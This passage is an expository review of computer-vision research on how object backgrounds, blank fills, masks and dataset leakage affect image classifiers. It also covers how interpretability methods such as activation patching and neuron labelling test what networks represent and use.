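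A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, had a shape bias of 34% and classified 63.0% of test pictures correctly. One version of the new training raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. A compromise between these two versions reached 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy.

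Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Blur alone raised shape bias to 41%, while reduced contrast alone raised it to 73%. They explain that removing faint patterns takes away much of the texture and leaves the object's large-scale structure. Showing the same degraded pictures in random order gave a lower shape bias than showing them in order of age.

In the standard cue-conflict images, a network can raise its shape bias by ignoring the texture behind the object, even if it treats the object as before. Maps of the image regions that mattered most suggest that some of this happened. The ordinary network gave more weight to small or scattered patches, including some in the background, while the new one relied more on the object. Testing both networks with the objects on a white background would show how much of the rise in shape bias from 34% to 90% remains.

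Lu and colleagues themselves warn that a high score needn't mean that a network recognises shapes. They tested networks on scenes whose parts form a large, hidden shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 found 9% of the shapes, and one trained on repainted photographs found only 14%, despite its high shape bias. The network with the new training found 36%, more than Gemini 2.0 Flash (21%) or GPT-4o (15%), two chat models that newer ones have since replaced.

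The texture half of the test has problems too. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which the supposed texture contains outlines of the object it came from. One "bottle texture", for example, is made from rows of bottles. A network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a small bottle, but the test counts this as a texture answer.

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between image features by removing one at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut photographs into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept.

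| | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 squares | Shuffled, 6 × 6 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 93% | 97% | 95% | 65% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ordinary ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, which the finer shuffle destroys, and not on texture. This agrees with what Baker and colleagues found about small stretches of edge. But the smoothing was weaker than the shuffle. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a typical smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The ResNet-50 might have lost far more accuracy if the smoothing had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. The photographs also kept their backgrounds, so each change affected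 the scene as well as the object.

Doshi and colleagues held texture and colour constant while changing the shape. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one animal or object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different one, such as an elephant, in another. They asked the generator for a grey background. A network that ignored the arrangement of the patches would give both pictures the same label, so it could never get both right. The score is the share of pairs in which both pictures are labelled correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right in one pair in 81.

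The ordinary ResNet-50 got 17% of pairs right. Of two vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy, the one trained with ordinary labels got 24% and the one trained on pictures and text with SigLIP got 78%. Training on repainted photographs greatly raised shape bias but made little or no difference to this score.

Models with higher anagram scores also tended to rely less on the background in ImageNet-9. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. A network that can follow the arrangement of an object's parts may be better at telling the object from its surroundings. But the networks also differ in their training methods and data, so the correlation doesn't show that one ability produces the other.

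### Do isolated objects exaggerate the role of shape?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long used photographs of objects cut out from their surroundings. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) argue in *THINGS* that such pictures may exaggerate the importance of shape in how the brain represents objects. They built an alternative collection of 26,107 photographs showing 1,854 kinds of object against natural backgrounds.

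The objection is about brains, but it could also apply to networks. On white, the outline of a dark object is the sharpest edge in the picture, and a network doesn't have to find it among leaves or furniture. The rise in shape bias on white seems to support this, but the background that Tartaglini and colleagues removed was evidence for the texture answer, and most of the rise could come from removing that evidence. An ordinary background, such as the kitchen behind a teapot, isn't evidence for the texture answer, so removing it wouldn't have this effect.

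Wolff and Wolff's results for full-size objects on a landscape and on white make a fairer comparison, because the conflicting texture is confined to the object in both cases. Shape bias was 55% with a landscape behind the object and 66% with white. The network gave shape answers for 32% of the images with a landscape and 44% with white, while texture answers fell only from 26% to 22%. The object was the same in both, so the white background made its shape easier to use. The result comes from one network and one kind of scene, and the network may have based some labels on the landscape, but it is the most direct support for the objection among these studies.

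Baker and colleagues' results limit the objection. Their silhouettes and figurines had plain backgrounds, and the networks still did badly when shape was the only good clue. A plain background can make shape easier to use, but only for a network that is able to use it.

A classifier may score high on a test like Massive Memory partly because outlines are easier to find on a white background than on a cluttered shelf. Photographs with natural backgrounds avoid this problem, but they let the classifier use context, such as a kitchen, to identify a teapot. Pasting the teapot onto unrelated scenes would keep the clutter without the helpful context, but the experimenter would need to check whether pasting affects the results.

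## Does a blank background leave the object unchanged for the model?

A cow on a white background has the same pixels as the cow in the original photograph, but a network may respond to them differently. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network needs a complete image, so the area where the pasture was must be filled with something. The network processes that fill as input too, and it is unusual input for a network trained on full photographs.

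Replacing the pasture with white even changes the network's output at the cow's own position. In a CNN, each layer calculates its output at one position from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often 3 × 3 positions. An output in the first layer then depends on a region three pixels wide, and one in the second layer on a region five pixels wide. VGG-16 also halves the resolution several times, which widens the region faster. Each position in its last convolutional layer depends on a region 196 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. In a vision transformer, every patch can influence every other patch from the first layer.

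### The Keyhole Aperture Probe

In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan measure how much the surroundings matter with a test they call the Keyhole Aperture Probe. It is a test of image search, in which a system gets an object from one photograph and has to find another object of the same kind. They used about 3,200 query objects from 80 COCO categories and a database of about 845,000 COCO objects. For each query, they:

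1. Replaced everything outside the object's mask with grey.
2. Ran the picture through a backbone, which produces a list of numbers for each position.
3. Averaged the lists from the positions inside the mask.
4. Found the database object with the most similar average, ignoring objects from the query's own photograph.

The search is correct if the two objects belong to the same category. Meivar and Avidan then repeated it with the background visible, still averaging over the same mask. The object's pixels, the positions in the average and the database all stay the same, so any change in the result must come from what lies outside the object. The score is

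retention = accuracy with only the object visible / accuracy with the full photograph

DINOv2-G, a large backbone trained without labels, found the right category for 88.2% of queries with the full photograph and 59.3% with only the object. Its retention is 59.3 / 88.2 = 67%, the highest of the ten backbones, and the lowest was 28%. The table shows six of the ten and includes retention for the smallest and largest thirds of the query objects.

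| Backbone | Full photograph | Object only | Retention | Smallest objects | Largest objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 88.2% | 59.3% | 67% | 30% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 68.2% | 45.0% | 66% | 24% | 92% |
| ViT-L | 75.1% | 44.2% | 59% | 22% | 90% |
| MAE ViT-L | 24.1% | 13.7% | 57% | 33% | 72% |
| SigLIP2-512 | 85.8% | 47.1% | 55% | 20% | 88% |
| EVA-02-MIM | 66.3% | 18.5% | 28% | 4% | 54% |

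Retention is a ratio, so an inaccurate backbone can still score well on it. MAE ViT-L has slightly higher retention than SigLIP2-512, but SigLIP2-512 is more than three times as accurate when only the object is visible. Meivar and Avidan therefore recommend reading retention alongside accuracy on the full photograph.

ConvNeXt-L, the only convolutional network of the ten models, also lost a third of its accuracy, so the effect isn't specific to transformers. With only one convolutional network to compare, it is hard to tell which design loses less accuracy.

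Object size affects retention far more than the choice between these two designs. Averaged over the ten backbones, retention was 20% for the smallest third of the objects, 42% for the middle third and 80% for the largest third. A small object covers only a few positions, all close to the grey, but it also shows less detail, which makes the scene more useful for classifying it. Either or both of these could explain the size effect.

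### What happens to the failed searches

Removing the background turned far more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. The ratio was 16 to 1 for DINOv2-G and varied between 4 to 1 and 52 to 1 across the backbones. With only the object visible, a bench matched an airplane, a pair of scissors matched a cell phone, and a toaster matched a remote control.

Many failed queries matched objects that had plain backgrounds in their own photographs. About a third of the failures matched a kite, and kites are one of the two COCO categories with the plainest backgrounds. To study this drift, Meivar and Avidan compared each query's list of numbers with the average for its own category, and with averages for objects on plain and on cluttered backgrounds. They used cosine similarity, so higher values mean more similar lists. These are the results for DINOv2-G on the queries that failed:

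| Compared with | Full photograph | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| Own category | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Objects on plain backgrounds | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Objects on cluttered backgrounds | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The failed queries became less similar to all three groups. They ended up closest to the plain-background objects because their similarity to that group fell least, so the "drift" is relative. The drop in the first row is large partly because it covers only failures, which by definition no longer match their own category. Over all queries, similarity to the object's own category fell only from 0.68 to 0.50, still well above the 0.38 similarity to the plain-background group.

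The comparison between plain and cluttered backgrounds is better evidence that the grey affects the object's representation, because the selection of failures doesn't obviously favour either group. The difference for DINOv2-G is small (0.31 against 0.28), but it was in the same direction for all ten backbones. The average leaves out the grey area, so any information that the background is plain must have reached the object's positions through mixing inside the network.

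### Lost information or a poor match?

The database objects kept their natural backgrounds, so a query object on a grey background had to match objects in ordinary photographs. This is how a real search system would usually work, but it means a low score has two possible causes. The backbone may fail to represent the isolated object, or it may represent it well but in a way that doesn't match the same kind of object in a photograph. Meivar and Avidan therefore treat retention as a measure of lost retrieval performance, and don't claim that a backbone is unable to represent the object alone.

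They also replaced the search with a linear readout for the 80 categories, and DINOv2-G's accuracy still fell from 91.7% to 60.5% when the background was blank. The drop is therefore not peculiar to the search method, but there is still a mismatch between training and testing, because the readout was trained on objects in full photographs. Orhan and Lake's readout for the Massive Memory objects was both trained and tested on white backgrounds. A backbone could do well on their test and still have low retention if the white background changed its representations of all the objects in a similar way.

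Meivar and Avidan's results suggest that some of the loss in score comes from a poor match between the model and blank backgrounds. They added a small set of trainable weights, less than 0.4% of the backbone's size, and trained it so that the output for a narrow view of an object resembled the original backbone's output for a wider view. They then tested EVA-02-MIM on INSTRE, a dataset for finding a particular object in other photographs. Its score with the background removed rose from 19.3 to 45.2, close to the 47.5 it now reached with full pictures. The object pixels in the queries were the same before and after training, so they must have held useful information that the original backbone failed to use when the background was blank.

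On COCO, the same training raised EVA-02-MIM's retention only from 28% to 44%. The COCO task was to search for any object of the same kind, often a small one. Some of the remaining loss may come from removing scene evidence that the object's pixels can't replace.

### Why the choice of fill can make little difference

Bersch and colleagues found that black, white and noise backgrounds lowered classifiers' accuracy by similar amounts, between 12 and 16 points. This similarity doesn't conflict with the Keyhole Aperture Probe, which compares a filled background with the natural one.

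Meivar and Avidan also found broad agreement between fills. The ten backbones ranked in nearly the same order with grey, black, blurred and shuffled backgrounds. Blur was the main exception in the size of the loss, evidently because even a heavy blur left some of the scene for the network to use. DINOv2-G's retention was 76% with a blurred background, but 63% when the background's pixels were shuffled, which preserves the colours but destroys the layout.

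A classifier's answer can also stay the same while its internal response changes. Suppose a network gives a cow a score of 9 for "cow" and 5 for "horse" in the original photograph, 6 and 4 on black, and 7 and 6 on white. The answer is "cow" each time, and accuracy drops only when another class outscores the correct one. A search among 845,000 objects is more sensitive, because a small change in the list can bring a different object to the top.

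As in Li's pasting check, gains and losses can also cancel out, so two fills with equal accuracy may cause errors on different pictures.

Object size may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. ImageNet photographs often show one fairly large object, while COCO includes many small ones. A hypothetical classifier that fell from 80% to 66%, a case within Bersch and colleagues' range, would have a retention of 82%. This is close to the 80% average for the largest third of objects in the Keyhole Aperture Probe.

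### Missingness bias

Researchers also cover regions of a picture with a fill to find out which parts a network relies on. They attribute any change in the network's output to the loss of the covered region, but Jain and colleagues found that the fill itself may cause the change, an effect they call missingness bias.

Researchers divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the squares. A ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of its answers had little to do with the photograph. The answers changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, so the loss of important parts can't be the whole cause. The network seems to have treated the pattern of black squares as an object.

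Jain and colleagues then examined LIME, a popular method for explaining a network's answer. LIME covers random sets of regions in a picture, 1,000 times per picture in this study, and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each region contributed to the original answer. If the covered squares make the network more likely to answer "crossword", the formula will partly measure that effect.

When LIME was run with eight fill colours, the regions it ranked highest for the ResNet-50 with one colour agreed with those for another barely more than random rankings would. Covering the highest-ranked regions changed the network's answer about as fast as covering regions in a random order, so this check couldn't distinguish LIME's explanations from random ones.

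Other colours, and a random colour for every pixel, gave much the same bias as black. Blur reduced it, but people could still roughly identify some of the fully blurred pictures. Two other remedies worked better:

- A vision transformer processes a set of patches, so the experimenter can leave some out and needs no fill. A small transformer treated this way usually kept its answer or gave a related one.
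- A ResNet-50 trained with half the squares blacked out became much less sensitive to them. But this is a different network, and what it relies on may differ from what the original relied on.

Classifiers tested on plain backgrounds may suffer less from this bias than LIME does, because a white field behind a teapot doesn't look like a crossword, and Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias with very large squares. In an experiment closer to background removal, they removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and checked the labels for the remaining objects. Blacking out the people changed a ResNet-50's labels more often than leaving out the same patches changed a transformer's.

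Dropping a transformer's background patches could also help to interpret the Keyhole Aperture Probe. This would remove the scene without adding grey that could mix into the object. Any difference from the ordinary grey test would show how much harm the grey does.

### Edges, outlines and size

Cutting out an object creates a sharp edge that wasn't in the photograph. Meivar and Avidan softened this edge and found that retention changed by only 1.2 points on average, while rotating the masks by about one degree changed it by less than half a point. Leaving a five-pixel ring of background around the object hardly helped either: in one count, 987 queries failed with only the object visible and 984 with the ring. If the cut along the object's outline were the main problem, moving it outwards should have prevented more of these failures. Together with similar checks on composites by Bersch and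 colleagues and by Li, these results suggest that edges have a small effect on average accuracy.

On a plain background, a network might identify the object from its outline alone. The outline is legitimate evidence if the task is to name the object, but it is a problem when the object is supposed to be absent, as with the black silhouettes in ImageNet-9.

A mask can also add information that the photograph didn't contain. For instance, if annotators traced bicycles loosely and bottles tightly, a network trained on the cut-outs could use the leftover strip of background to tell them apart. A network trained only on ordinary photographs couldn't have learned this cue, so the risk is mainly to networks and readouts trained on the edited pictures.

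Changes in scale can affect a result even when a study isn't testing them. Bersch and colleagues resized every object in their composites and then limited its width and height separately, which changed its aspect ratio by roughly 15% on average. This distortion hardly varied with the distance between object and background, so it can't explain why accuracy fell with distance. But it could contribute to the difference between the composites and the original photographs, and Bersch and colleagues warn against attributing that difference to the background alone.

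### When a plain background gives away the class

Even a background that looks the same in every picture can reveal the class. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) cut a 20 × 20 pixel square from the top left corner of each picture in several datasets and trained VGG-16 networks on the squares alone. For comparison, he trained networks on the full pictures.

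| Dataset | Contents | Full pictures | Corner squares | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 | 20 objects on a turntable | 100% | 27.8% | 5% |
| Yale Faces | 15 people | 70% | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Caltech 20 | 20 kinds of object, some on plain white or black | 36.6% | 12.7% | 5% |
| Imagenette | 10 ImageNet classes | 59% | 17% | 10% |

The COIL-20 result is the most striking because those squares look blank. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) credits the discovery of this bias to Model and Shamir (2015), and a similar finding for face datasets to Dhar and Shamir (2021). A fixed camera photographed each COIL-20 object every five degrees as it turned. If the lighting or camera temperature shifted slightly between objects, all 72 pictures of one object would share a faint trace of the conditions under which they were taken. Some of those pictures are used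 for training and others for testing, so a network could use the trace to identify the object.

The other rows are harder to interpret. The corner of an Imagenette photograph may contain water or grass, which is ordinary context, and Erukude notes that the method can confuse the two. The Yale Faces test had only 90 pictures, so 17.7% is 16 correct answers, compared with six from guessing. The chance figures also assume equally large classes. When the classes differ in size, a network can beat chance by always naming the largest one.

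The problem is more obvious when only some classes have a plain background. Erukude dropped the "fruit" class from another dataset because its pictures had white backgrounds, so a network could have learned to associate white with fruit. Two white backgrounds may also differ, because a photographed backdrop contains slight noise from the camera's sensor, while a digital fill has exactly the same value at every pixel. Meivar and Avidan used this difference to search ILIAS, another image-search collection, for edited pictures. They found a digital fill in 17.1% of the query pictures but only 0.6% of the photographs in the database.

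A classifier trained on ImageNet can't use the COIL-20 traces, because its training included no pictures from those sessions and it couldn't have learned which trace belongs to which object. The risk is greater when a network or readout is trained on part of a set and tested on the rest, as Orhan and Lake's readout was with the Massive Memory pictures. Those pictures came from many sources, which makes a shared session less likely. Still, if several pictures in a category came from the same seller, small differences in the white background or file compression could help identify the category. Training a network on only the corners of the pictures would show whether this happens.

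### The check in ICONIC-444

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger ran a check of this kind on their own dataset, *ICONIC-444*. A sorting machine photographed small items such as nuts and grains as they fell in front of a blue light, so the background was nearly uniform from the start. The researchers trained ResNet-18s on three versions of a task with seven classes of almond, where chance accuracy is 14.3%.

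| Trained on | Tested on originals | Tested on uniform blue background | Tested with the almond removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.60% | 91.35% | 13.97% |
| Uniform blue background | 95.79% | 94.97% | 13.97% |
| Almond removed | 18.81% | 18.81% | 18.81% |

With the almond removed, the first two networks scored 13.97%, about the same as chance. The third, which trained on the background alone, scored 18.81%. It may have scored higher by giving the same answer to every picture, rather than because the background leaked a little information about the class. A network that did this would score the same on all three tests, and its score would equal that class's share of the test set. The third network's error stayed close to the value for pure guessing during training, which supports this explanation.

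Krumpl and colleagues conclude that the backgrounds contain no useful information about the class. Their result is good evidence for this but not proof, because the network could have failed to learn a faint trace of such information. They report similar results for other items, including wheat.

The table also isolates the effect of a fill unusually well. The network trained on the originals lost 4.25 points when uniform blue replaced the natural blue. The natural blue apparently gave it no help with the class, so the loss can't come from missing context. The editing didn't destroy much of the almond either, because the network trained on uniform blue scored 94.97% on the same pictures. The most likely cause is that the edited pictures differed slightly from the first network's training pictures. If a change from one blue to another can cause a four-point loss, the same kind of mismatch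 could explain some of the 12 to 16 points that classifiers lose on black, white and noise.

### Controls for a careful test

No single control separates the loss of the background from the side effects of removing it. A careful test would include these:

- Put the object back on its own background, as Li does, but count every answer that changes.
- Use at least two blank fills and compare the answers picture by picture.
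- Run the network on the fill with no object, and list its wrong answers when the object is present. If the same few classes keep appearing, the fill may be suggesting them.
- Keep the object at its original size, shape and position, and report accuracy separately for small and large objects.
- Soften the edge of the mask and move it slightly inwards and outwards. If the object is supposed to be absent, use a hole that doesn't follow its outline.
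- Place the object on unrelated real scenes as well. Meivar and Avidan did this with INSTRE objects, and accuracy fell for all ten backbones, for eight of them at least as much as on grey. Those losses can't be due to a blank fill.
- Train a classifier on the background alone, using corner squares or pictures with the object removed. Compare its accuracy with the share of the largest class as well as with one divided by the number of classes.
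- Train a new readout on filled pictures and test it on other filled pictures. If accuracy recovers, the backbone's output still contained the information, and the original readout couldn't use it in that form. If accuracy stays low, the object's own pixels may not be enough for that backbone.

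## What can these tests show about the inside of a model?

A background-controlled test records a classifier's answers. Researchers often want to claim more, for instance that a network represents the object separately from the scene. It helps to distinguish three levels of claim, because each needs different evidence:

- **What the model answers.** The network labels a cow "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand.
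- **What a readout can recover from its activations.** A unit is one channel of a network, and its activations are the numbers it outputs for a picture. If a linear readout can tell from the activations whether the cow stood on grass, they contain that information.
- **What the computation uses.** The answer changes when someone alters the activations that carry the information about the grass.

If swapping only the background changes the model's answer, then the background affected that answer. But the swap doesn't show which units in the model carried the effect.

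### Two classifiers that agree on white

The animal-only and ground-first classifiers from the opening example get the same score on white but very different scores on swapped ground. To see how the three levels come apart, suppose that each has just two units (all the numbers are invented). The animal unit outputs 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and is right 95% of the time. The ground unit outputs 1 for grass, −1 for sand and 0 for white. Each classifier calculates

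score = animal unit + w × ground unit

and answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The animal-only classifier has w = 0 and the ground-first classifier has w = 3. For a cow on sand, the first gets a score of 1 and answers "cow", while the second gets 1 − 3 = −2 and answers "camel". For a cow on white, both get 1.

| Test | Animal only | Ground first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on white | 95% | 95% |
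| Accuracy of a readout that names the ground from the units | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on ground from the other species | 95% | 5% |
| The same, with the ground unit set to zero | 95% | 95% |

The high score on white shows that the animal is enough for the right answer, but the classifier may still use the ground when it is present. The readout can't distinguish the two classifiers either, because both contain perfect information about the ground even though only one uses it. Their answers differ when the ground is swapped, and setting the ground unit to zero shows which unit is responsible.

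Even this last test can miss the effect if the experimenter runs it on the original photographs. The ground-first classifier scores 95% on them whether its ground unit is on or off, because the animal predicts the label as well as the ground does. Turning the unit off changes up to 20 of its 200 answers, but the corrected answers and new errors cancel out.

A low score on white is ambiguous too. A third classifier could also have w = 0, and so ignore the background, but score 95% on swapped backgrounds and only 70% on white. If its animal unit did worse on white because it was trained on animals with scenery around them, the low score would come entirely from distribution shift. Something similar probably happened to the ICONIC-444 network that lost four points when one blue background replaced another.

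### Information that a network contains but does not use

Real networks also contain information that they don't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers trained to count objects. They used linear readouts to find where the activations contained the count. They then used activation patching to test which activations affected the answer. This means running the network on two versions of a picture and copying some activations from one run into the other.

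Reading the count from the activations and changing those activations gave different results. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions strongly affected the answer, although a readout could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a readout could recover the count accurately from the objects' positions, but changing the activations there had no effect on the answer. One likely reason is that these networks gather the information used for the answer in a separate summary position, so the other positions no longer affect the answer by the final layer.

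*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also accepts images. The experimenters measured how well directions in one layer's activations distinguish two kinds of task. Random directions averaged 82.5% accuracy, while the direction with the strongest effect on the model's behaviour reached only 54.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The result shows that the problem extends beyond small networks that count, although Qwen3-VL-8B isn't an image classifier.

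*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) explains why the brain signals that predict a response can differ from those that cause it. A signal can predict a response without causing it if something else causes both. A signal that does cause the response can add nothing to a prediction if its whole effect passes through another signal that the prediction already includes. The same reasoning applies to networks. A unit for fur might affect the answer "cow" only through a later unit for cows, and a readout with access to both could give the fur unit no weight.

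Networks can easily learn information about backgrounds during training. When Bracci and colleagues trained networks on a small set of pictures with systematically controlled backgrounds, even arbitrary pairings of object and background strongly affected the networks' representations. This supports the second level of claim, but the invented ground unit shows why the third doesn't follow.

### Brains and networks on grey

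*Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural networks care deeply about object background* (Loke, Seijdel and colleagues, 2023) compared the internal responses of people and networks to the same objects on different backgrounds. Sixty-two people viewed pictures while EEG recorded the electrical activity at their scalps. Each picture appeared for 34 milliseconds and showed a bird, cat, fire hydrant, frisbee or suitcase, either on plain grey or on an artificial pattern of low, medium or high complexity. The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

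An EEG signal and a network layer have no units in common, so the researchers compared how much the response changed from one picture to another in people and in each layer. Then they checked how well these differences matched three simple possibilities: that the response depends on whether there is a background, on how complex the background is, or on the kind of object.

In people, the presence of a background affected the signal from about 87 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the background's complexity from 91, and the kind of object from 110. The kind of object also had a much smaller effect. Early layers of the networks likewise responded mainly to the background, and the kind of object mattered more in later layers, especially in the deeper networks. In AlexNet, however, even the output still grouped the pictures by background.

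Loke and colleagues conclude that brains and networks both separate the object from its background before categorising it. They also argue that this shared step is the main reason networks can predict brain activity. The layers that best distinguished pictures with a background from those without also tended to match the EEG best. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.62 in ResNet-50 to 0.99 in AlexNet.

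Their control with untrained networks makes the first conclusion less certain. Networks with random weights also distinguished objects on grey from objects on patterns. This requires no learning and no information about which pixels belong to the object, because a patterned picture has more edges and contrast than a grey one. In the later layers of trained networks, the distinction faded as the kind of object became more important, but it persisted in the untrained networks. This is better evidence for separation, and it suggests that training reduces the background's effect on later responses.

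All of this evidence is about what the activations contain. Loke and colleagues didn't alter any activations to see whether the network's answers changed. They also warn that their artificial backgrounds gave no clue to the object's category, so people and networks had to separate the object from the background to do the task. A park behind a frisbee does give a clue, and a network could use it without separating the frisbee from the park.

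### Giving a unit a word

Other researchers look at single units and give each a word, a procedure called neuron labelling. Ke and colleagues used the Massive Memory pictures to label the units of CVCL, the network trained on a child's headcam video and the speech recorded with it. They wanted to know whether it had learned visual concepts for which it had never heard a word, such as "rug". Their method, CLIP-Dissect, has four steps:

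1. Make a list of possible words. Theirs had 30,427, taken from the child's recordings, the 30,000 most common English words and the names of the Massive Memory classes.
2. Use CLIP to score how well every word fits every picture in a chosen set.
3. Run the same pictures through CVCL and record one activation per unit and picture, for example the average over all positions.
4. Give each unit the word whose CLIP scores rise and fall across the pictures most like the unit's activations.

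The labels come from CLIP, not from CVCL. A unit gets the label "rug" if it tends to respond to the pictures that CLIP scores as most rug-like, but it might be responding to a flat rectangle or a woven texture. Every unit gets a label, even if the best match is poor. Ke and colleagues show examples of labels that don't fit the pictures their units respond to most, and call these labels spurious.

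They then counted how many of the dataset's class names had become the label of at least one unit. The share was over half for CLIP and for a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, just under half for CVCL, and about 28% for a copy of CVCL with random weights in its image network.

An untrained network gets 28% of the class names, compared with just under 50% for CVCL. The evidence of learning is the difference between those figures, and a labelled unit on its own is weak evidence that training produced a concept. Random units still respond to simple image features such as colour and edges, and some of those features will happen to correlate with a class. The choice of pictures probably also helps, since words like "rug" and "stapler" are bound to fit some of these pictures much better than others.

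### Testing the labels

Labels can be spurious, so Ke and colleagues tested whether the labelled units could recognise objects. For the word "rug", they took the unit that best matched it and ran the same kind of four-picture trials as Vong and colleagues, where chance is 25%, but they counted a trial as correct if the picture of the rug activated that unit more than the other three pictures did.

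| Network | Classes named in the child's recordings | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| DINO, trained on the same child's video without words | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| ResNeXt-50, trained on ImageNet | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| CLIP | 91.6% | 88.7% |

When CVCL matched the pictures to words in the usual way, it was right only 36.2% of the time. The higher score of 79.5% suggests that its image network can distinguish many isolated objects that CVCL can't connect with their names. The DINO network, which was trained without any words, did about as well, so this ability seems to come from the video.

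The scores are stronger evidence if the researchers tested the units on pictures they hadn't used to label them. Ke and colleagues use the Massive Memory dataset for both labelling and testing. They mention 406 test items among its 3,406 pictures, which would be consistent with using 15 pictures per class for labelling and about two for testing. But they don't say whether they left the test items out of the labelling.

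Suppose 2,000 units respond to pictures at random, so that each is right on about 25% of trials. The unit that does best on 17 pictures of rugs will be right on about half of them, but on only about 25% of new ones. Ke and colleagues chose units by their match with CLIP rather than by their accuracy, and an accuracy of about 78% is well above half, so choosing and testing units on the same pictures probably can't explain the whole result. Simple image features might explain more of it. For example, a unit that responds to anything long and thin would usually pick a pen out of four objects. The obvious comparison is the random-weight network's accuracy on the same test, but their table of scores doesn't include it.

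The test is also easier than it looks. A trial is a success if the rug activates the "rug" unit more than all three of the other pictures do. If the rug does so against any one picture with probability p, the success rate is p³, which is 78% when p = 0.92. In that case, 8% of the roughly 3,390 other pictures, or about 270, activate the unit more than a typical rug does, while there are only about 17 rugs. Such a unit carries information about rugs, but nobody could use it to find them in the collection.

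Ke and colleagues also use ratings of the age at which people learn words as evidence. Among the class names they found in CVCL's units, those missing from the child's recordings were rated as learned at 6.8 years on average, compared with 5.0 for those in the recordings. They take this as a sign that the network's visual understanding is more advanced than its vocabulary. But adults speaking to a child under 26 months tend to use words that children learn early, so the same difference could appear with any network.

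### The pictures decide the label

A unit's most activating pictures depend on the pictures it sees. Here is an invented unit that responds to large green areas, with its activations for pictures from three different sets:

| Set of pictures | Highest activation | Second highest | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on white | Green apple, 4 | Green bucket, 3 | "Apple" |
| Photographs of animals | Cow in a pasture, 9 | Horse in a field, 8 | "Cow" |
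| Landscapes | Lawn, 10 | Hillside, 9 | "Grass" |

The unit is the same each time. The label "apple" is the most misleading, because an apple activates the unit far less than a lawn does. The highest activation in a set of images can still be low compared with the unit's activation on other images.

This is a particular problem for isolated objects. Pictures of objects on white contain no grass, sand or kitchen walls, so they can't reveal a unit that responds to those things. The unit will be given the name of some object instead. For example, one of CVCL's units could respond to the carpet in the child's home, which is background in most frames, and be labeled "rug". So although all the labels name objects, this doesn't show that the network's units represent objects rather than backgrounds.

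Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a stricter method that takes account of where in the picture a unit responds. They collected photographs in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and marked the areas of each photograph above it. They then compared these areas with the annotators' marks:

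IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". They add up the pixels over all the relevant photographs, give the unit the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score exceeds 0.04. A unit that responded to the grass around cows would do badly on "cow", because its areas would lie outside the animals. CLIP-Dissect works with one number per picture, so it lacks this safeguard.

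A score of 0.04 is low. If a unit's areas and a concept's areas each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to overlap by only 77 pixels to reach it (77 / 1,923 = 0.04). When Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues also note that the method depends on the annotated photographs, and a unit that responds to something nobody marked will score badly.

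They also tested whether single units have any special status. They replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so the concepts line up with individual units more than chance would produce. But because the mixtures kept all the information, a layer can support the same answers even when very few of its units match a recognisable concept. If no CVCL unit matches "stapler", the network may still be able to recognise staplers from a combination of units.

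### Is a "butterfly unit" a butterfly detector?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that calling units "object detectors" greatly exaggerates how selective they are. Their main example is a unit in AlexNet that responds to monarch butterflies. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most, 98% show monarchs, which is above the 75% threshold earlier researchers had used to call a unit an object detector.

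Of the 60 pictures that activated the unit most, 59 showed monarchs, but the 721,536 pictures in the analysis included 1,241 monarchs. The other 95% of the monarchs activated the unit less, and 72 didn't activate it at all. Lowering the threshold caught more monarchs, but more than 99% of the pictures above the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else weren't monarchs.

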